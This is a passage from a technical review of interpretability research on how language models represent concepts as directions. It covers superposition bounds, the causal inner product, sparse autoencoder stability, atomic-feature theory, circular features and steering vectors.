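Fitting many directions into the space helps little unless later layers can recover the coefficients. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions this recovery requires when at most k of the m coefficients are nonzero and all lie between −1 and 1.

If any method of recovery is allowed, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. This is a central result of compressed sensing, which Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho developed around 2006. The recovery method selects the list of coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the activation. Two lists with k nonzero entries each can produce the same activation only if some combination of at most 2k directions cancels out. A random matrix A rules this out by roughly preserving the length of every such combination. There are on the order of (m/k)^(2k) ways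 to choose the 2k directions, and the chance of failure for each choice falls exponentially with d. By a union bound, failure is therefore unlikely for any choice once d exceeds some multiple of k log(m/k). The method requires A to be known, and whether data can determine A is the separate problem of the uniqueness of sparse dictionaries.

Linear readout needs more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m suffice, again up to a factor that depends on the permitted error ε. They use each direction as its own probe and make the set incoherent with μ = ε/k. At most k overlaps contribute to any readout, so the error stays below k × ε/k = ε. Substituting this μ into the incoherence bound gives the k² factor.

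No choice of directions and probes can do much better, because at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary. The proof of this lower bound uses the m × m table of responses b_i·a_j. The table has rank at most d because the vectors have d coordinates, and its diagonal entries must be close to one because each probe has to detect its own concept. By a 2003 theorem of Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of concepts therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

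The readout can tolerate an error of ε, so one interfering pair is not enough for a contradiction. Garg and colleagues therefore draw a graph with a point for each concept and a line between every two that interfere. Every large group of points contains a line, so Turán's theorem gives a minimum number of lines in the graph, which implies that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of those responses have the same sign. If a text activates exactly k concepts from this same-sign group, the readout's error exceeds ε.

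The same bound holds if a probe only has to use a threshold to tell present concepts from absent ones. Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't help much.

### Worst and typical inputs

The k² comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of k concepts, including the worst one. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the fifty that overlap most with an absent concept's direction have an average overlap with it of about 0.065. If a text contained exactly those fifty concepts, the readout for the absent concept would be about 3.2 instead of zero. For a typical set of fifty concepts, the error is 0.11.

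One can repeat the proof for a typical text. Fix the k active concepts before drawing the directions. Given a_j, the error in the readout for concept j is a sum of kd random signs divided by d, or slightly fewer if j is active. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). The union bound now runs over m readouts, and it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2m/δ).

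About k log m dimensions are enough when k of m concepts are active. With a million concepts, fifty of them active, an error of up to 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 7,600 dimensions, which is within reach of existing models. Under the same conditions, the guarantee for all inputs requires about 645,000 dimensions, which is more than existing models have.

But the typical case assumes that which concepts occur together is unrelated to which directions overlap. Real text may well violate this assumption. "Cat" and "pet" often occur together, and a model may represent them with similar directions. Their overlaps would then add up as in the worst case, though probably less severely. How well linear readout works in a real model depends on this relation between meaning and overlap at least as much as on m.

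### Directions that nearly coincide

Directions do not have to look random for linear readout to work. A slightly simplified version of the construction by Garg and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which all the concept directions nearly coincide, starts with random unit vectors c_i that use all but two of the dimensions. Let v and w be unit vectors along the two spare axes, and set

a_i = c_i + s v and b_i = c_i + s w.

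Because v and w are perpendicular to each other and to every c_i, the response b_i·a_j is exactly c_i·c_j, so v and w do not affect the readouts. With s = 10, however, the cosine is about 0.99 between any two concept directions and between any two probes. The cosine between a concept's direction and its own probe is about 0.01.

This example depends on its vectors having length ten. Accurate readout requires b_i·a_i to be at least 1 − ε, so if no direction or probe is longer than L, the cosine between a_i and b_i is at least (1 − ε)/L². For small ε, L = 10 allows a cosine of about 0.01, but L = 1 forces it close to one. The model has no noise, but in practice a probe of length ten amplifies unrelated noise in the activation ten times as much as a probe of length one.

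A high cosine between two concept directions is not by itself evidence that they interfere, because it may come from a component that all the directions share and that the probes ignore.

### Token vectors and toy models

Real vectors often have such a shared component. Luisto measured the cosines between all pairs of input token vectors in 13 mostly small and older models. These are the entries of the lookup table, before any layer has acted on them. Four of the models, with the values for random vectors of the same width, show the range:

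| Model | Width | Mean cosine | Spread (standard deviation) | Spread if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| T5-large | 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.27 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| DistilBERT | 768 | 0.53 | 0.102 | 0.036 |

For random vectors, the mean cosine would be zero. With a large vocabulary, the mean cosine equals the squared length of the average of all the unit token vectors, so GPT-2's value of 0.27 means that this average has length 0.52. Subtracting the average from each vector would remove most of the effect. The spread of the cosines is harder to explain. In all 13 models, it is between 1.3 and 3.2 times as large as for random vectors.

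This shows that token vectors are not random draws, but it is weaker evidence that concept directions are not. If each token vector is a sum of several concept directions, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" will be similar because the words share concepts, even if the concept directions are random.

In a toy model, researchers can choose the concepts, so this problem does not arise. In the classic study, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained a small network to compress a list z of artificial features into fewer dimensions and rebuild it as ReLU(AᵀAz + c), where c is a learned list of offsets. The matrix A compresses the list and its transpose rebuilds it, so the network writes and reads each feature with the same direction.

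When features were active most of the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rare, it stored more of them than it had dimensions, and their directions formed regular shapes. For instance, five equally important features in two dimensions could form a pentagon, with overlaps of 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the other pairs. Large negative overlaps do little harm here because ReLU removes negative readings. The network also tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occurred together and opposite directions to features that did not, which put the unavoidable overlap where it did the least harm. Svozil likewise argues that two features can overlap with little harm if a language model never has to read them at the same time.

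Liu, Liu and Gore built on this toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) to explain scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's loss as it grows. When the network stored many more features than it had dimensions, the squared overlaps and the loss both fell roughly as 1/d. They measured the overlaps between the output vectors of openly available language models and found roughly the same relation to width.

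This makes the random model's scaling look realistic, but it cannot show that the arrangement is random. By the Welch bound, the lowest possible average squared overlap is also close to 1/d. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it is 87% of the random value, so a carefully structured set of directions would give almost the same curve as a random one. Training could also produce small overlaps without randomness, since gradient descent makes independent concepts nearly perpendicular in the 2024 model of Jiang and colleagues.

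### The causal inner product

All these overlaps use the ordinary inner product, but a change of coordinates can alter the angles between directions without changing any predictions. Yao and colleagues note that versions of the linear representation hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two models that make identical predictions count as the same, angles have no meaning without a further principle.

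Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose using a causal inner product, which makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be in both French and Russian.

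The search for a causal inner product starts from pairs of words that differ in a single concept. For a concept W, Δ_W is the difference between the output vectors of such a pair, for example "queen" minus "king". Like the output-vector differences discussed earlier, Δ_W acts as a probe for W. The concept direction for W must be perpendicular, in the ordinary sense, to the Δ of every concept separable from W. A causal inner product converts each probe into the matching concept direction, so the two coincide after a suitable change of coordinates.

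The last step uses statistics of the vocabulary. If one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French says little about whether it is masculine or feminine. Park and colleagues turn this into the assumption that the inner products of a random output vector with the directions of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Let C be the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The assumption is then compatible with the inner product

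⟨Δ_W, Δ_Z⟩ = Δ_W · C⁻¹Δ_Z,

and the concept direction for W is C⁻¹Δ_W. In practice this amounts to whitening: multiply the output vectors by C^(−1/2), so that they vary equally in every direction, and then use the ordinary inner product. The assumptions leave d numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to one for convenience without a principle that singles out this choice.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests whether word pairs that differ in the same concept have vector differences that point in a similar direction. It uses LLaMA-2 with seven billion parameters, 4,096 dimensions and 32,000 tokens, and 27 concepts with between 4 and 63 word pairs each. For each pair, it averages the vector differences of the concept's other pairs and measures how well the left-out pair's difference lines up with that average. Pairs for the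 same concept lined up much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The one clear exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

Most of the 27 concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, with larger values among the ten verb concepts and among the four language pairs. Several lists share words, which makes this pattern less informative. For example, if one concept runs from "add" to "adding" and another from "add" to "added", both differences contain minus the vector for "add", so the cosine between them would be about 0.5 even if all output vectors were random.

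The ordinary inner product did fairly well in LLaMA-2 too, which surprised Park and colleagues. It failed mainly for word frequency, which overlapped with many separable concepts. In Gemma-2B it did not reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still worked. This may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output.

The theory applies only to the last layer and to concepts that show up as a choice between two single tokens, which makes it hard to apply to something like flattery. Park and colleagues say that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers.

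### Hierarchies, simplices and random baselines

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no word differs from an animal word only in not being about an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such cases by giving a feature such as "is an animal" a vector ℓ_animal whose length matters as well as its direction. In whitened coordinates, the inner product of ℓ_animal with the output vector of any animal word is |ℓ_animal|², and with that of any other word it is ideally zero.

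From this they derive a rule for hierarchies. Moving an activation from "animal" towards "mammal" should make mammals more likely relative to other animals without changing the probability that the next word is an animal. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is therefore perpendicular to ℓ_animal. They also prove that, if contexts can produce every combination of probabilities for the categories, the vectors of k categories form a simplex, a shape with k corners in k − 1 dimensions. The vectors for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles would form a tetrahedron. They report support for the theory in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

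The objection is that almost anything passes these tests. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) repeated the experiments with made-up categories, each a list of unrelated words, and found the same perpendicular vectors and polytopes. The same vectors and polytopes also appeared with an untrained output matrix filled with random numbers.

It is easy to see why in an idealised case. Suppose whitening made all output vectors perpendicular and equal to one in length. Take any list of n words and let ℓ be the average of their vectors. Then take any n′ words from that list and let ℓ′ be the average of theirs. Each word in the shorter list contributes 1/(nn′) to the inner product of the two averages, so

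ℓ·ℓ′ = n′ × 1/(nn′) = 1/n = |ℓ|².

Hence ℓ·(ℓ′ − ℓ) = 0, which is the rule for hierarchies. It holds for any list of words and any subset of it, whether or not the words have anything in common. A real model has more tokens than dimensions, so its output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Checking whether points form a simplex is an even weaker test, because any k points do so unless one of them lies in the flat space through the others. That practically never happens by chance when k is much smaller than d.

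Golechha and colleagues also object that joy and sadness come out perpendicular, although they are opposites. This objection is less convincing because a text can be both joyful and sad, or neither, so separate features for the two need not point in opposite directions. The results for random words and untrained weights are a more serious problem, because they show that the reported shapes are not evidence of anything the model has learned.

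In a conference talk on the hierarchy paper, Choe and colleagues presented a relevant control, though not in reply to the objection. They compared the cosines between concept vectors with distances in the WordNet hierarchy and with the cosines between shuffled vectors, and concluded that the real cosines capture how concepts are related. This kind of test is better because it can show which concepts overlap, not only whether most of them are perpendicular.

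In the idealised case, the average vector for a list of n words has a cosine of √(n′/n) with the average vector for n′ of those words, so a category with a quarter of its parent's words has a cosine of 0.5 with the parent. Random output vectors would therefore also reproduce much of the hierarchy, because the word lists are nested. A convincing control would keep the nesting and shuffle which words fill the lists.

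The objection does not affect the earlier test on word pairs. If the output vectors were random, we would not expect a left-out pair to line up with the average of the others unless the pairs shared words. The objection also does not show that trained models lack hierarchical structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), for instance, traces hierarchical geometry to word co-occurrence statistics, which are specific to real language.

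### Tests across model families

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) applied random baselines to a larger set of 17 models from several families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, using the same 27 concepts as Park, Choe and Veitch.

They first tested a practical use of the causal inner product: predicting a concept's vector in one language from its vector in another. They did this by rotating one space onto the other, with or without whitening first. They also tried whitening with fake covariance matrices that had the right eigenvalues but random axes. Over 68 combinations of models and language pairs, real whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and fake whitening beat it 51.0% of the time. The specific axes did not matter, but real whitening did not help either, so this is mainly a negative result about one application and provides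 little evidence about whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

Their next comparison is more informative about random mixing. The output vectors of a model vary much more along some axes than along others. Acharya and colleagues scored how a vector's squared length is distributed over these axes, with positive scores for vectors that favour the high-variance ones. In four models, they compared differences between the output vectors of concept pairs with 1,000 differences between random tokens:

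| Model | Random pairs | Concept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Concept differences favoured the high-variance axes in all four, and random differences did not. This is evidence that concepts occupy particular parts of the output space, which random mixing would not predict.

For activations, Acharya and colleagues found the opposite. The difference in means between activations for the two words of a pair scored −0.28 on average across the 17 models, so concepts seemed to favour the low-variance axes. This average needs careful interpretation, because a direction drawn uniformly at random also gets a negative score, since it spreads its length evenly over all axes and most of them have little variance. In the Qwen models, where they report both scores, random directions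 scored between −0.16 and −0.21 and concepts between −0.22 and −0.40.

Another of their measures allows the comparison for every model. It is the share of total variance covered, counting down from the highest-variance axis, by the axes that together hold half of a vector's squared length. The average was 0.93 for concepts and 0.76 for random directions. Concepts scored clearly higher than random directions in 14 of the models, almost the same in the two small Llama models, and lower in OLMoE. Linear probes trained on activations also got negative scores, but in Qwen2.5-3B they hardly differed from random directions (−0.19 versus −0.18).

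The causal inner product may explain, at least for the last layer, why output vectors and activations differ in roughly the way that Acharya and colleagues observed. Under this inner product, multiplying a difference of output vectors by C⁻¹ gives the matching concept direction. This divides each component by the variance along its axis, which shifts weight from high-variance axes to low-variance ones. This explanation is simpler than the one Acharya and colleagues suggest, which is that the transformer rotates concepts into lower-variance parts of the space as it processes text.

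Concept directions overlap more when they favour some axes over others. If the directions are random with variances λ_1, …, λ_d along the d axes, their average squared overlap is roughly Σλ_i²/(Σλ_i)² instead of 1/d. The inverse of this ratio acts as an effective number of dimensions. In a model of width 4,096 whose concept directions spread evenly over only 1,024 dimensions, the typical overlap would be 0.031 instead of 0.016. Fifty active concepts would then cause readout noise of about 0.22, twice as much as if the directions spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions.

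## Evidence for and against a decomposition into concept directions

Random mixing describes how concept directions might be arranged, but it assumes that activations are sums of such directions. The strength of the evidence for this assumption depends on whether one tests the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis or the weak version, which covers only some concepts. For activations, the strong version means that a sum of concept directions accounts for almost all of the activation on almost every text.

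The weak version becomes testable once it names a concept. If two texts differ only in concept i, the linear model gives

h′ − h = (z_i′ − z_i) a_i,

so the differences for many such pairs should all be parallel, whatever else the texts are about. If they point in very different directions, concept i has no single direction at that layer, though other concepts still might. Most of the 27 word-pair concepts passed a similar test on the output vectors of LLaMA-2.

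If the strong version is true, the unexplained part of the activation should shrink towards zero as researchers add directions, and separate searches should find the same directions. The coefficients should also be able to vary separately. If two coefficients only vary together along a curve, the curve is a more natural unit than either direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder tests the strong version

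A sparse autoencoder searches for the whole sum at once, without labelled concepts. For each activation h it computes a list of coefficients and then a reconstruction:

z = σ(Wh + c), ĥ = Dz + b.

The columns of D are the learned directions, which together form a dictionary. There are usually several times as many of them as the activation has dimensions. The rows of W are the matching probes. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, it keeps only the k largest, while older versions use ReLU and penalize the sum of the coefficients. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the squared error |h − ĥ|² small. If the strong version is true and training succeeds, the columns of D should approximate the concept directions.

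Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained such a network on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 directions and 64 nonzero coefficients per token. Its explained variance was 0.89, so the squared error was 11% of the variance of the activations.

An error of this size can greatly affect the later layers. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with the reconstructions of a leading autoencoder of the time usually makes the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find.

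The error does not refute the strong version on its own, because it could consist of rare concepts that the dictionary is too small to include rather than structure that no set of directions would capture. A small error does not confirm the strong version either, because a large enough dictionary can approximate almost any data. Tests of whether the model uses the dictionary's directions provide better evidence.

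### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* makes the strong version precise enough to prove things about it. Its postulate is that there are M unit directions, the columns of A, and a list z(x) of coefficients for every text x, such that the model's vector for the text is exactly Az(x). The coefficients are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero. There is no noise term. The matrix A also has to satisfy

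|Av| ≥ γ|v|

for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. As in compressed sensing, this makes the coefficients recoverable, because no combination of 2K or fewer directions can cancel out.

The first theorem concerns rival dictionaries that also reproduce every vector exactly and satisfy the same condition. It assumes that every group of K directions occurs together in some texts, with coefficients varied enough that they don't all fit into a few lower-dimensional subspaces. Then a rival of the same size and sparsity must be the original dictionary with its columns reordered. No rival can reproduce every vector with fewer than K active directions per text, and a rival with fewer directions in total must use at least 2K of them on some texts. The original directions are called atoms for this reason.

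The proof connects each atom to every rival direction needed to reconstruct it. If the rival always uses fewer than 2K directions, every group of atoms is connected to at least as many rival directions as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, each atom can then be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival is at least as large as the original.

Real autoencoders are too small to contain every atom, and they only approximate the data. The second theorem, the recovery principle, deals with this case. Let p_i be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. Take a dictionary with m directions and at most K active at a time, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It then contains a close match for atom i whenever

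p_i ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The theorem also requires that no atom be a near-constant companion of another, since nothing could separate two atoms that always occurred together. The idea of the proof is that a dictionary that fits well has to reproduce each common group of atoms with a matching group of its own directions. If one group contains "tree" and "sidewalk" and another contains "tree" and "river", their overlap isolates "tree".

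Larger dictionaries should therefore contain more of the atoms, starting with the most common. But if p_i falls as a power law, i^(−α) with α > 1, the guarantee covers only on the order of m^(1−1/α) atoms. With α = 2 that is √m, or 64 of the 4,096 directions in one dictionary and 362 of the 131,072 in another, up to an unknown constant. Autoencoders trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share. The theory thus predicts that dictionaries share a core of directions, but not how large it is.

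Three predictions follow. Many directions in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different data should share the atoms that are common in both datasets. The third is that sufficiently large dictionaries should contain features for both broad concepts and their special cases, such as "pet" and "dog". This needs a separate theorem because a text about a dog is always about a pet, which violates the assumption that no concept always accompanies another.

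The theorem for hierarchies guarantees less about directions. If "dog" never occurs without "pet", then

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + λz_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog − λa_pet)

for any λ ≥ 0. Both sides have the same number of active coefficients, and these are active on the same texts. The data can therefore determine when the "dog" feature is active without determining which way its direction points, so there may be no unique direction to add if one wants to steer towards dogs.

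### Dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions

The researchers tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which a search engine, for example, can use to compare texts. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the vectors for 90 million texts, varying the number of directions in powers of two from 512 to 131,072. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

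Of the 4,096 directions in the fourth-smallest dictionary, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching features by the texts on which they were active gave lower figures, 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

For the second prediction, they split the training data in several ways, for instance by separating datasets built from Wikipedia from all others. Pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 directions each shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the perpendicular axes along which data vary most, the median overlap was 1% and the maximum was 15%. Principal components are known to be sensitive to the data, so this comparison is a fairly lenient test of the dictionaries.

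The third test used word prefixes, cities and biological species, which have known hierarchies. On average, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 directions recovered every level of these hierarchies best, but some features did not improve steadily with dictionary size. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, one feature responded to between 88% and 100% of the words starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 directions, the best feature for "a" still responded to all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of the others, which had their own features. In the largest dictionary, a general "a" feature again responded to at least 93% of each group.

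The theory explains this with "molecules", which are learned directions that mix several atoms. If a dictionary has room for only two pet directions, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The "a" feature no longer disappeared at intermediate dictionary sizes when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active directions as the largest ones, so the limit on active directions may be the main cause.

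Molecules also matter for how much concept directions overlap. Among 22 prefix features in the Gemini dictionaries, the median cosine was 0.144 in the dictionary with 32,768 directions and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. If the smaller dictionary's directions are mixtures that share an atom, much of the overlap between related concepts comes from the autoencoder, and the atoms may be nearly perpendicular.

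These results are good evidence that part of the dictionary is a property of the model and its data, but weaker evidence for the postulate. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 46 degrees, which is too large to count as the same direction for steering, and a 30% failure to match is too high for an exact law. The vectors also come from models trained to produce good summaries of texts. The paper names the residual streams of ordinary language models as a next step.

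### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The evidence from the residual stream and MLP outputs of such models is more mixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its probe and its direction each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 directions shared only 30% of them. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, dictionaries of 32,768 directions shared 42%, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no match in any other.

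Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

They also found that the shared fraction falls as dictionaries grow. This is compatible with the recovery principle, which guarantees a growing number of common atoms but a shrinking share. The principle has more trouble with the fact that the result depends on the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with different seeds on GPT-2 and compared several other designs, this time matching directions only. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable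 if it reappeared in at most 5%:

| Autoencoder | Active per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 4% |

The most stable design reconstructed the activations least accurately. More training improved stability, but about 8% of the main TopK design was still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

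The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them from the reconstruction raised the prediction loss much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often.

The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned stayed much the same. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane. In such a region,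 the subspace is identifiable (the data determine it), but the separate directions are not.

### Random baselines

Some of the usual evidence for sparse autoencoders needs a control. Researchers often ask a language model to describe the texts that activate a feature, then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on features from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from copies with random weights. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. When they replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

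The noise control suggests that random transformers yield describable features because they still give each token a consistent vector, and a feature that is active on one particular word is easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies mostly still responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoders may describe a random network correctly, since the network does something simple with its inputs. Their result shows that a good description of a feature is not evidence that the model has learned a concept.

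Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline had random directions and another had random probes. A third kept each direction's cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or above during training. On the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, such baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.79 on explained variance (0.85 for the trained autoencoders), 0.87 on interpretability (0.90), 0.69 on detecting a concept from a few features (0.72), and 0.73 on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.72).

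The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that is enough to turn the direction noticeably towards something learned. Comparing seeds would still detect this baseline, because two such directions with unrelated starting points have a cosine of only about 0.36 even if their free parts are identical, which is too low to count as a match.

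Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders succeed when the strong version is true by construction. They drew 3,200 directions uniformly at random in 100 dimensions and activated about 20 at a time, as in the random-mixing model from the previous section. When all directions were active equally often, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, despite reaching an explained variance of about 0.67. When some directions were active much more often than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active.

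The second result is roughly what the recovery principle predicts. The first is a reason not to read too much into failed searches, since three methods failed on data where a fourth succeeded. The setting is also probably more crowded than a real model. With k of m concepts active, compressed sensing needs some multiple of k log(m/k) dimensions. Here k log(m/k) is about 100, which is also the number of dimensions in the space. For 50 active concepts out of a million it is about 500, well below the 4,096 dimensions of a mid-sized model.

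Gerasimov and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a control in which they also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The feature descriptions could still score well, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. Agreement between seeds therefore reflects something that training adds to the language model, and about half of the features in a TopK dictionary for the trained GPT-2 are stable.

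### Circles and curves

A single direction does not seem to represent some concepts adequately. In 2024 Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. They called such a feature irreducible if it does not split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. They also changed the position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The effects on the answers indicated that the models use the circle in their calculations.

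Days of the week arranged in a perfect circle fit the equation h = Az. With two perpendicular directions u and v, day number t is cos(2πt/7) u + sin(2πt/7) v. Neither coefficient means anything by itself, because a pair of axes at any other angle would fit equally well. One could instead give each day its own direction in the plane. The directions for neighbouring days then have a cosine of 0.62, and a probe along Monday's direction gives 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday and −0.90 on Thursday. A threshold on the probe's output can still pick out Monday, but that output isn't a latent coefficient for Monday.

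The atomic theory excludes this second option because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, which the condition on A forbids when K is at least 2. Its uniqueness theorem does not cover the two axes either, since their coefficients occur only in the few combinations that lie on the circle. This is a plausible explanation for unstable features. Paulo and Belrose suggest that training with different seeds may linearize a non-linear feature in different ways, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who argue that such disagreement is to be expected for concepts with several dimensions.

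*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* replies that curves can arise from atoms whose coefficients are correlated, even if their directions are unrelated. It reports small sets of features that reproduce curved arrangements of dates and colours. For example, suppose each of the seven days has its own perpendicular direction, and a text about one day activates that day with coefficient 1 and both neighbours with 0.5. The seven activations then span six dimensions around their average, but 81% of their variance lies in a single plane, where they form a regular heptagon, so a plot of the two main components would show the days arranged in a circle.

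A circular plot therefore doesn't show which account is right. The two accounts differ over the remaining 19%, which would exist only if there are seven directions, in which case the model could use it. Engels and colleagues' interventions favour the circle for calendar arithmetic, at least in the models they tested. On that account, steering from Monday to Thursday means moving along a curve, and the vector to add depends on the starting day.

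### Directions that depend on context

A concept can also have different directions in different contexts. Suppose it shifts activations by (1, 0) in fiction and by (0, 1) in news reports. The average shift is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the shift in either context. One can compute an average shift for any concept, so the existence of a difference-in-means vector is not evidence that the concept has a single direction.

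Braun measured how closely the separate differences agree, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The better the differences in a set agreed with their average, the more reliably the average steered the model. Steering also worked better when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the direction of their average difference. For the same behaviour, training prompts written in different ways gave vectors that had clearly different directions but steered about equally well.

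Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line approximates the behaviour's representation poorly. The results fit that explanation, but the activation differences can also point in different directions because the two texts in a pair differ in concepts other than the intended one. In that case, a single direction that the pairs fail to isolate could still represent the behaviour well.

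A more radical objection is that a direction may not stand for a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a steering vector that makes a language model do a different task when added at each of four lengths. He also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. If a direction stood for one concept, a longer vector should mean more of that concept, and adding two vectors should combine their concepts.

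Hewitt's vectors are clear counterexamples to the idea that every direction has a fixed meaning. They are weaker evidence against the linear model of activations, which describes the vectors that arise from text. An optimiser that can adjust thousands of coordinates may well find vectors unlike any the later layers received in training, and those layers are non-linear. Hewitt grants that additive steering and linear probes often work well, and argues that researchers should test each intervention instead of relying on the hypothesis to predict its effects.

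### Individual neurons

All these dictionaries are meant to replace a more obvious set of units, the neurons of the MLPs. Each neuron computes a number g_n from the activation and adds g_n w_n to the residual stream, where w_n is a fixed output vector. The MLPs' total contribution is therefore exactly a weighted sum of directions, all of which are in the model's weights. Researchers looked for alternatives to neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which superposition could explain.

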